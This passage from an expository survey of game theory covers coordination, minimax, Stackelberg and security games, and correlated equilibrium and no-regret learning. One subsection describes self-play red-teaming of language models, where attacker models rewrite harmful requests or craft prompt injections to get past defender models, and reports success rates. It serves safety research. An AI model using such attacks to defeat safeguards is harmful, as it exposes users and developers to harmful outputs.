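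Swapping the names "heads" and "tails" leaves the payoff table for the first puzzle unchanged, so no criterion that uses only payoffs can explain why people choose heads. Schelling showed the same thing with two puzzles about money. When two people had to divide $100 by writing down claims that did not exceed the total, 36 out of 40 claimed $50. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax bill, most chose to pay $10 and $15. The two problems have the same logic, because the second is equivalent to dividing a $25 refund, but mentioning incomes moved the focal point away from an even split.

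Which option stands out also depends on the players. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, which may be why they thought of Grand Central, and only a mathematician would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular field. An option can also stand out because it is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. To predict play, an analyst therefore needs to know the players' shared culture and history and how the options were described to them. Copies of one language model may share much of this, as discussed in a later section.

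### The electronic mail game

A focal point works only if each player expects the other to see it, expects the other to expect this, and so on. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which no finite number of these layers of expectation is enough.

The example can be adapted to the Stag Hunt. Suppose there is a 51% chance that the stag has left the forest, in which case hunting it yields 0 whatever the other hunter does. Otherwise the payoffs are the usual ones. Only the row hunter can see whether the stag is there. If it is, the row hunter's computer sends a message to the column hunter's computer. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each hunter then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

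1. A row hunter whose computer has sent nothing knows that the stag is gone, and hunts hare.
2. A column hunter whose computer has sent nothing has received nothing. Either the stag is gone, which had probability 0.51, or the first message got lost, which had probability 0.49ε. If ε is 1%, the chance that the stag is there is less than 1%, so this hunter hunts hare too.
3. A row hunter whose computer has sent one message knows that the stag is there but has had no confirmation. Either the message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely. So the column hunter has probably received nothing and, by step 2, hunts hare. Stag therefore pays less than 2, and the row hunter takes the hare.
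4. A column hunter whose computer has sent one message is in the same position. Its confirmation is more likely to have got lost than the reply to it, so by step 3 the row hunter is probably hunting hare.

The same reasoning applies to every higher number of messages. With ε at 1%, an average of 99 messages get through when the stag is there. Both hunters then know that it is there, and usually each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers, but they still hunt hare. If the stag's presence were common knowledge, both hunting it would be an equilibrium.

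Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. The confirmations themselves cause the failure, which is odder still. If the first computer sends a single message and the second sends nothing back, there is an equilibrium in which the row hunter hunts stag after sending the message and the column hunter hunts stag after receiving it. The row hunter's expected payoff is 4(1 − ε), which is more than 3 as long as ε is below 1/4. The hunters still lack common knowledge, but the row hunter is 99% sure that the message arrived. With endless confirmations, each hunter always thinks the other is probably one message behind.

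*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. People may not behave this way, however, since a hunter whose screen shows 20 needs more than forty rounds of deletion to rule out stag.

### Global games

Rubinstein's hunters fail to coordinate because of a possibility that both know to be false. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) uses a similar effect to choose between equilibria. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with some private error. The paper proves that, in games with two players and two actions each, iterated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

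In their stag hunt version of the argument, the hunters are uncertain about the value of a hare, h, which depends on how many hares are in the forest. A shared stag is still worth 4, and a hunter who hunts stag alone still gets 0. Before looking, the hunters consider all values of h equally likely within a range that extends from below 0 to above 4. Each then makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of h.

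1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, because a hare is then worth more than even a shared stag.
2. Now take a hunter whose estimate is exactly 4. The other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is at least a 1/2 chance that the other hunts hare. Stag pays at most 2 and hare pays 4. The hunter strictly prefers hare, and so does one whose estimate is slightly below 4.
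3. That lowers the point above which both are certain to hunt hare. A hunter at the new point again thinks there is at least a 1/2 chance that the other hunts hare, so stag again pays at most 2. The point keeps moving down until hare itself pays only 2.
4. The same process runs upwards from the other end. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag. At 0 the other hunts stag with probability at least 1/2, so stag pays at least 2 and hare pays 0. This point moves up until it also reaches 2.

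Each hunter therefore hunts stag if its estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above 2. In the original game h is 3, so both hunt hare. The cutoff matches risk dominance, since the products of the deviation losses, (4 − h)² and h², are equal when h is 2. Levin (2006) observes in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty* that the surviving equilibrium can be inefficient. When h is between 2 and 4, both hunters would do better if they both hunted stag.

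Economists have applied this to bank runs and currency crises, where each investor's best choice depends on how many others stay. The full argument requires players to reason through many rounds. If each estimate is off by at most 0.01, two estimates differ by at most 0.02, so each round moves the cutoff by less than 0.02, and getting from 4 down to 3 takes more than fifty rounds. But Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a player can reach the same choice without this reasoning by treating every possible share of the others choosing an action as equally likely and responding to that.

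The result also depends on what the players are unsure about. If everyone knew that h was between 1 and 3.5, nobody would have a dominant strategy at any estimate and the argument could not start. The errors must also concern something the hunters share. In Rousseau's story, which gave the game its name, a hunter abandons the stag because a hare runs past. Van Damme and Carlsson model this by giving each hunter an independent probability ε of meeting an unusually tempting hare. Hunting stag except when tempted is then an equilibrium if 4(1 − ε) is at least 3, so the efficient outcome remains possible as long as ε is no more than 1/4. They concluded that the choice between the two kinds of uncertainty must depend on the situation.

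According to *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007), uniqueness also depends on how precise the private signals are relative to the public ones. A market price that everyone can see may bring back several equilibria, but it is hard to tell whether it does when nobody knows what the signals are in real life.

With more than two players, the selection rules can select different equilibria. Suppose three hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag. By the formulas in van Damme and Carlsson, Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects hare when a hare is worth more than 38% of a share of the stag, while the global game selects hare above 33%. For two hunters, both thresholds are 50%. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the uniqueness result to games with many players and actions in which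 a player gains more from raising its own action when others raise theirs. They found that which strategies survive can depend on fine details of the noise.

### Whether talk solves the problem

The obvious remedy is for the hunters to talk first and promise each other to hunt stag. Aumann's objection to such promises doesn't apply to the basic Stag Hunt, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does and so has no reason to mislead anyone.

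Clark and colleagues tested both kinds of game with 160 subjects, who each played ten rounds against different opponents. In the game with a safe hare, pairs reached the efficient equilibrium 2% of the time without communication and 70% of the time when both players first announced their intentions. In Aumann's version, announcements raised the figure only from 5.5% to 18.5%, and raised miscoordination from 27% of outcomes to 47%. Subjects announced stag about as often in both games, but when both players had announced it, more than 96% of subjects then chose it in the first game and fewer than half did in the second.

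That result appears to support Aumann strongly, but Charness got a very different one from games of Aumann's type. One player in each pair sent a written message before either acted, and 86% of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with 13% to 21% in games without messages. The difference between the two studies remains unexplained. The riskiness of the payoffs doesn't account for it, because one of Charness's games required a player to be 7/8 sure of the other before hunting stag, as in the game used by Clark and colleagues, and its efficiency rate was also 86%. Charness's subjects didn't simply feel bound by what they had written, since only 12% of those who promised to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma did so. Having one speaker rather than two might matter, but two-way messages had worked better than one-way messages in an earlier experiment where hunting hare was safe.

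The order in which players choose an action and a message seems to matter. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose the action first, and much less clear if they choose the message first. When Charness made senders commit to an action before writing, behaviour moved towards Aumann's prediction. Past behaviour may also persuade players when talk doesn't. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* reports experiments in which talk was more effective than seeing the other player's previous action when the payoffs made talk credible, and less effective when they did not.

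## Zero-sum games and games with a leader

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' interests are directly opposed, and the problem of choosing among equilibria disappears. Each player can find a good strategy without predicting its opponent.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose a guard can protect one of two targets, worth 4 and 1, and an attacker picks a target without seeing the guard's choice. If the attacker picks the unprotected target, the guard loses that target's value and the attacker gains the same amount. The table lists only the guard's payoffs, because the attacker's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

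| Guard game | Attack first | Attack second |
|---|---|---|
| Guard first | 0 | −1 |
| Guard second | −4 | 0 |

If the guard protects the first target with probability p, it loses 4(1 − p) on average when the attacker goes for the first target and p when the attacker goes for the second. The guard minimizes the larger of these losses by making them equal, at p = 0.8. It then loses 0.8 on average whatever the attacker does. By the same reasoning, an attacker who goes for the first target with probability 0.2 gains 0.8 on average wherever the guard stands. The attacker mostly goes for the second target, which is worth less, because the guard is mostly at the first.

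Each player has prepared for the worst, and the two calculations give the same number. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928, is that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. If A is the table of the row player's payoffs, and x and y are the players' mixed strategies, then

max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy = v.

The left side is the highest payoff the row player can guarantee against an opponent who knows its mixed strategy. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the column player can limit the row player. The two sides are equal, and their shared value v is called the value of the game. A strategy that maximizes a player's worst-case payoff is called a security strategy, or maximin strategy.

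The minimax theorem has a short proof from Nash's existence theorem, following the reasoning in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021). Let v be the row player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The column player is making a best response, and because the game is zero-sum, this gives the row player the lowest payoff its strategy can receive. The row strategy therefore guarantees v. Similarly, the column strategy holds the row player to at most v. Neither player can guarantee itself more, so both are using security strategies.

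All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore have the same value, and their strategies are interchangeable, as *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes. If one player uses a strategy from one equilibrium and the other player uses a strategy from another, the pair is also an equilibrium, so the two can't fail to coordinate as the hunters could. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least the game's value on average against any opponent, rational or not, which is what von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted from a solution. But it doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent. In Matching Pennies, playing heads and tails with equal probability averages zero even against someone who always shows heads.

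A linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the row player's security strategy. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff in row i and column j, the program is

maximize v subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

One constraint per column is enough, because a mixture of columns gives an average of their payoffs. For the guard, the constraints are −4(1 − p) ≥ v and −p ≥ v, and the solution is p = 0.8 and v = −0.8. Computers can solve very large programs of this kind.

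### When the payoffs are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy need not guarantee a player the equilibrium payoff. In Chicken, a driver who yields gets at least 2, and no mixed strategy guarantees more. The mixed equilibrium gives each driver an expected payoff of 14/3, but a driver who follows it by yielding with probability 2/3 gets an average of only 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 against someone who always dares.

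Playing safe has a price too. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2011) gives this example:

| Safety game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Bottom | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Playing bottom guarantees the row player 50. In the only equilibrium, the row player mixes evenly and expects 52, but the same mixture earns 45 if the column player always plays right. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that when an equilibrium gives a player exactly its security level, the player's security strategy is also a best response, so choosing it does not lower the player's expected payoff.

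In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a compromise between a Nash equilibrium and a security strategy. In a safe equilibrium, a player plays a best response on the assumption that, with probability ε, its opponent will minimize the player's payoff and will otherwise play a best response. Setting ε to 0 gives a Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives a security strategy. Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium always exists and that, for ε below 1, finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In one game with three targets, the defender should use its Nash strategy if ε is below about 0.31, its security strategy if ε is above about 0.57, and a different mixture in between.

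In Chicken, an opponent does the most harm by daring, so a driver who thinks the chance of a hostile opponent is above 1/3 should yield. Below 1/3, the driver's strategies from all three original equilibria are still part of some safe equilibrium, so the driver must still choose among them. The driver also needs a value for ε, the probability that the opponent is hostile. Ganzfried notes that an opponent may look irrational just because it values the outcomes differently or has computed another equilibrium, and such an opponent is unlikely to choose the most harmful action.

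### Training against an adversary

An image classifier can misread a picture after an attacker changes it very slightly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the defence as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ the average of [max over δ of L(θ, z + δ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, z for a training image, δ for a change the attacker may make to it, and L for the loss, which measures the network's error. Training searches for a change that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The search may miss the worst change, so the trained classifier can still fail against a better attacker.

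Generative adversarial networks, a leading method of generating images in the late 2010s, have a similar form. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the simplest version as a zero-sum game. At its ideal equilibrium, generated images have the same distribution as real ones, and the discriminator always outputs 1/2. This result assumes that both players can choose any function. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the usual minimax result no longer holds when the players instead choose the weights of neural networks. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that some of these games have no equilibrium.

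Suppose one player picks x to minimize f(x, y) and the other picks y to maximize it. A general form of the minimax theorem requires f to be convex in x (curving upward or flat) and concave in y (curving downward or flat). Mixed strategies meet this condition because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but a neural network's loss usually doesn't meet it.

The order of moves then matters. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example f = sin(x + y), where the minimizer chooses x and the maximizer chooses y. If the minimizer moves first, the maximizer can make the payoff 1. If the maximizer moves first, the minimizer can make it −1. As in Matching Pennies without mixed strategies, no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by changing its own choice.

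A min-max solution is the first player's best choice when the second player will respond to it, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose the first player chooses x to minimize f = −x² + 5xy − y², and the second chooses y to maximize it. The point where x and y are both 0 is a min-max solution, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium even locally, because with y fixed at 0 the first player would gain by moving x in either direction. If the second player can respond to that move, the best response is y = 2.5x, which makes the payoff 5.25x², so the first player does best to keep x at 0.

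Jin and colleagues argue that the sequential version fits both kinds of training, because the opponent responds to a given classifier or generator. They prove that, in idealized settings, the stable end points of a standard gradient method are local min-max solutions, apart from degenerate cases. Training can still cycle without settling (see the section on learning). The order of moves can become irrelevant again when the players randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria always exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomize.

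### Attackers and defenders for language models

Researchers now train language models to attack and defend against each other. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the defender, or a harmless one to look dangerous. The defender answers, and loses if a separate judge model finds that it gave a harmful answer or refused a harmless request.

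Liu and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealized version of the game, the defender answers every prompt safely. Suppose the defender answered some prompt unsafely, for a payoff of −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so its strategy would not be a best response.

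This guarantee holds only if a refusal always scores at least 0, the attacker can send any prompt, and training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe in the judge's view. A trained attacker sends only the kinds of prompt it has learned to write, and the theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium.

Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only average payoffs if the defender randomizes, as language models usually do. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender could give 19 good answers worth 1 each for every dangerous one worth −1 and still average 0.9. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender plays a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe refusal is always available, every answer is then safe, but this conclusion is almost the same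 as the assumption that the defender always responds optimally.

In experiments, both methods help but fall well short of the guarantee. Liu and colleagues report safety improvements of up to 95%, but the averages for four standard models were between 33% and 45%. Their method reduced the success rate of a multi-message attack system against their largest model only from 76% to 66%. Wen and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models and cut the success rate of one set of single-message attacks from 36.5% to 2.3%. An attack system that could try ten multi-message strategies per request still succeeded on 85% of requests, down from 95%.

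Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They instead reward the attacker for making the defender answer harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. In the ideal game, this change would make no difference to the defender, which can respond to each prompt regardless of the attacker's reward. It matters in training because the attacker's reward affects which prompts the defender is trained on. On one benchmark, their method reduced harmful responses from 31.6% to 4.7%, compared with 16.8% for Liu and colleagues' method.

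OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. The attacker specialized in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. When it trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so they used many defenders at once. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 partly on the attacker's prompt injections. In test scenarios outside that training, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues don't claim to have reached an equilibrium, and they write that robustness is far from solved. *DACE* (2026) describes a related problem, in which defenders forget how to resist earlier attacks, and counters it by replaying old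 attacks during training.

### The advantage of committing first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, observes it and plays a best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the best commitment given how the follower will respond. When a developer releases a language model, the developer is the leader and attackers are followers, because the developer has already fixed how the model responds and attackers can study it by sending queries. This is true even though the attacker speaks first in each conversation.

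Commitment can be valuable when the payoffs aren't opposed:

| Commitment game | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

U dominates D for the row player, so if the players move simultaneously, the row player chooses U, the column player responds with L, and the row player gets 2. If the row player can commit to D, the column player chooses R and the row player gets 3. The commitment has to be binding, because once the column player has chosen R, the row player would rather switch to U and get 4.

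The row player does better still by committing to an even mixture. The column player then expects 0.5 from either action, and if it chooses R, the row player gets 3.5 on average. An equilibrium in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If the tie went the other way, the leader would get only 1.5. The leader can avoid that risk by playing D 51% of the time, which makes R strictly better for the follower and still gives the leader 3.49. In the safety game above, the row player gets 52 from its even mixture at the Nash equilibrium, but 80 if it commits to that mixture and the column player breaks ties in its favour.

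In 2006, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to find the leader's best commitment by solving one linear program for each follower action. Each program finds the mixture with the highest payoff for the leader among those that make that action a best response, and the leader then picks the best of these mixtures. In the commitment game, let d be the probability of D. L is a best response if d is at most 1/2, and the leader's payoff is then 2 − d, with a maximum of 2 at d = 0. R is a best response if d is at least 1/2, and the leader's payoff is then 4 − d, with a maximum of 3.5 at d = 1/2. The leader therefore commits to the even mixture.

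### Security games

A security game is a Stackelberg game in which a defender commits to a random schedule and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. In a small example, the guard with two targets should still protect the first with probability 0.8, because a security strategy in a zero-sum game is already chosen as if the opponent knows the mixture. The guard would lose 1 by always protecting the first target and 2 by protecting each target half the time.

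In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on this idea to randomize vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Conservation groups have tested related programs for patrols against poachers. Attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one is little evidence that the schedule prevents them. Rangers can count the snares that poachers leave, but a patrol may find more snares because it is searching better or because there are more poachers.

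The defender also needs to know what the targets are worth. In an example from *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026), a ranger plans patrols from a prediction of where the elephants are, while poachers may know the elephants' actual locations. If the guard's first target is actually worth 9, protecting it with probability 0.8 allows an expected loss of 1.8. The best schedule would protect it with probability 0.9 and halve the expected loss.

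Two further objections are that the attacker may not have observed the commitment and that it may make mistakes. In the commitment game, a follower who hasn't seen the commitment and expects the usual equilibrium plays L, so a leader who committed to D gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have got without committing. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models a follower who makes mistakes by choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. If λ is 2, the even mixture gives the leader an expected payoff of only 2.5, because the follower is indifferent and chooses L half the time. Committing to D gives it about 2.76. Neither objection affects the guard in the zero-sum game, whose expected loss is 0.8 whatever the attacker knows or does.

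## Correlated equilibrium, no-regret learning and the price of anarchy

In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the drivers crash one time in nine because each of them randomizes independently. A traffic light that shows green to one driver and red to the other would prevent crashes. Each driver can infer the other's colour from their own, so both are willing to obey. If the light favours each driver half the time, they average 4.5, slightly less than the 14/3 they get from mixing. Both drivers can get a higher average payoff from a signal that reveals less to each of them.

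### Signals that players want to follow

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends to each driver its own part of the pair. The drivers know the probabilities but don't hear each other's recommendations. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Formally, for every player i, every action aᵢ it may hear and every alternative bᵢ,

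Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ.

In Chicken, suppose the mediator puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except the crash. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard "dare" or "yield", so its expected payoff is (2 + 6)/2 = 4 from yielding and (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5 from daring. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5.

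The mediator can have both drivers yield together more often, as long as a driver told to yield does not prefer to dare. Let r be the probability of each outcome in which only one driver dares, so both yield with probability 1 − 2r. Obeying "yield" is a best response if 2r + 6(1 − 2r) ≥ 7(1 − 2r), so r must be at least 1/4. Each driver averages 9r + 6(1 − 2r) = 6 − 3r, which is highest when r is smallest. At r = 1/4, both drivers yield together half the time and each averages 5.25. By the formula for games like Chicken in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (Forges and Ray, 2024), no correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff. A public lottery over the three Nash equilibria cannot give both drivers more than 14/3.

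The players need only correlated private information, and a mediator is just a convenient way to describe it. In Aumann's example, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. The row driver learns only whether it picked A, and the column driver learns only whether it picked C. If the row driver dares only on A and the column driver only on C, they reproduce the distribution that pays 5 each.

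Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) gave a reason to expect correlated equilibria even where nobody has designed any signals. If players have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes its expected payoff given its information, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Unlike Aumann and Brandenburger's argument for Nash equilibrium, this one doesn't require players to know one another's conjectures. It depends mainly on the common prior, because without it common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out any outcome in Chicken.

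Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which the recommendations are independent, so every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium. The conditions are linear in p, so a linear program can find the best correlated equilibrium of any game small enough to write as a table. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some games with very large or infinite strategy sets, finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Correlation doesn't help in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma nobody would obey a recommendation to cooperate, and in a zero-sum game a correlated equilibrium gives each player the same payoff as a Nash equilibrium.

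In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, people often follow such recommendations, but far from always. In Duffy and Feltovich's 2010 experiment with a Chicken game, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. Bone and colleagues chose payoffs that made obeying equally profitable whichever action the mediator recommended, yet subjects obeyed "yield" 75% of the time and "dare" only 65%. It is hard to tell why subjects disobey. They may, for example, misjudge the conditional probabilities or doubt that the other player will obey.

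### Committing before hearing the recommendation

A weaker concept, coarse correlated equilibrium, comes from Moulin and Vial's work in 1978. Each player must now decide whether to let the mediator choose for it before hearing the recommendation. A player who declines has to pick one action in ignorance of what the mediator drew. The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every action bᵢ,

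Σ p(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sums run over all combinations of actions a. When every player has only two actions, this condition and the stricter one allow the same distributions, so Chicken can't show the difference. Moulin and Vial used a larger game:

| Moulin and Vial's game | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
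| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Suppose the mediator puts probability 1/3 on each cell of the diagonal from top left to bottom right. A row player who accepts earns an average of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. A row player who declines earns an average of 8/3 by always playing top, 8/3 by always playing centre, or 1 by always playing bottom. The column player's figures are the same in a different order, so both players accept.

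The players would not obey their recommendations if they could hear them before committing. A row player who hears "bottom" knows that the column player heard "right", and would get 4 from top instead of 2 from bottom. Top strictly dominates bottom, and left strictly dominates middle for the column player. Iterated deletion leaves only top with left, which gives each player 3 and is the game's only correlated equilibrium. Players who can bind themselves in advance therefore gain 1 each by agreeing to sometimes take actions that no rational player would choose freely.

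Forges and Ray also describe a 2020 experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta, in which fewer than 10% of pairs accepted a similar device for similar games. But about 70% of subjects accepted a lottery with the same payoffs when the choice was purely individual, so risk alone doesn't explain the refusals.

### Regret and how to avoid it

Coarse correlated equilibrium would be a minor curiosity if players needed a mediator to reach it. Its importance comes from a connection with learning. Suppose the same players meet for T rounds, and write aᵗ for the actions in round t. Player i's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight:

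max over b of Σₜ uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵗ).

Swap regret is how much more the player would have earned under the best systematic replacement of its actions, such as yielding whenever it dared. It is never smaller than ordinary regret, because replacing every action with the same one, as in "always yield", is one of the replacements considered.

The two drivers from earlier, who always play a best response to each other's last move, alternate between both daring and both yielding. Each averages (0 + 6)/2 = 3. Against the same moves by the other driver, each driver would have averaged 3.5 by always daring and 4 by always yielding, so its regret is 1 per round. If it had yielded whenever it dared and dared whenever it yielded, it would have averaged (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, so its swap regret is 1.5 per round.

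A learning rule has no regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the other players do. No deterministic rule can achieve this, so the player has to randomize. An opponent who knows a deterministic rule can predict each choice and assign it a loss of 1, and every other action a loss of 0. After T rounds the player has lost T. Hoefer points out in *Learning and Correlated Equilibria* that these losses are spread over N actions, so always playing at least one of those actions would have lost no more than T/N.

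The multiplicative weights algorithm is a simple way to do so. *MW Updates and Implications* (Xu, 2024) states it for losses between 0 and 1, and any bounded payoffs can be converted to this form.

1. Give each of the n actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose every action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the round, find out what each action would have cost, and multiply its weight by 1 − ε times that cost.

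To bound the regret, follow the total weight. If the player's expected cost in a round is c, the total shrinks by a factor of 1 − εc, which is at most e^(−εc). After T rounds the total is therefore at most n·e^(−εL), where L is the player's total expected cost. The best single action, with a total cost of C, still has a weight of at least e^(−εC − ε²T) as long as ε is no more than 1/2. One action's weight cannot exceed the total, so taking logarithms gives

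L − C ≤ (ln n)/ε + εT.

Setting ε to √(ln n / T) makes the right side 2√(T ln n). With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most about 304, or 0.03 per round. With 1,000 actions it is at most 0.053 per round, so the algorithm still works well when there are many actions. A player can use it without knowing the other players' payoffs or how they reason.

### From no regret to equilibrium

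Suppose that every player uses a no-regret rule, not necessarily the same one. Let p be the record of play, the share of the T rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. Player i's average payoff is Σ p(a) uᵢ(a), and the average it would have earned from always playing b is Σ p(a) uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ). These are the two sides of the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If no player's regret per round is more than ε, then p satisfies every such condition to within ε, and as ε goes to zero, p approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If every player's swap regret per round goes to zero, p approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The proof is the same, except that it treats separately the rounds in which the player chose each action.

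*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) shows how calibrated forecasts can lead to correlated equilibrium. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Suppose each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best response to them. In every round where a player chose a particular action, that action was a best response to the forecast. It is therefore also a best response to the average of those forecasts, and calibration ensures that this average matches what the opponent did in those rounds. So the player would not have gained by switching to another action throughout those rounds.

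Foster and Vohra's result requires players to break ties in a fixed way. If both players in Matching Pennies forecast a 50% chance of heads every round, each is indifferent, so both could show heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Their forecasts would be calibrated, but the coins would always match and the column player would lose every round.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a rule, called regret matching, that requires no forecasting. A driver who has just dared works out how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had yielded every time it dared. It switches to yielding with a probability proportional to that amount, and otherwise dares again. If all players follow this rule, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. Their *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated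 Equilibrium* gives a similar result for players who see only their own payoffs and don't know how many other players there are.

These theorems concern the average over all rounds, and play in any single round can look nothing like it. Suppose two drivers rotate through the three outcomes without a crash. Their record is the correlated equilibrium that pays 5, and neither has any regret, because always daring or always yielding would have averaged 14/3. But every third round both yield, and a driver who had noticed the pattern would dare in that round. Regret doesn't register the missed opportunity because it compares the driver only with simple alternatives. Even the average need not settle. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the record under their rule either converges to a Nash equilibrium without mixing or keeps leaving the set of correlated equilibria, by ever smaller distances. (A later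 section covers no-regret rules that cycle.)

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that whether the average is good enough depends on its use. Someone running a simulation can compute the average and keep it, which works well in a two-player zero-sum game, where the players' average mixtures approach security strategies. But a real population's long-run average reveals little about what the population is doing today.

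They also cite a more damaging result, that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win has a payoff of 1 and anything else 0, and each player can also throw away 0.1 while making any of the three moves. Wasting the 0.1 is strictly dominated. A mediator chooses at random among the six combinations without a tie and has both players waste 0.1 every time. Each player wins half the time and averages 0.4. A player who instead always plays rock and wastes nothing faces rock, paper and scissors equally often and averages only 1/3. The players accept the mediator's plan because they gain more from avoiding ties than they lose by wasting 0.1.

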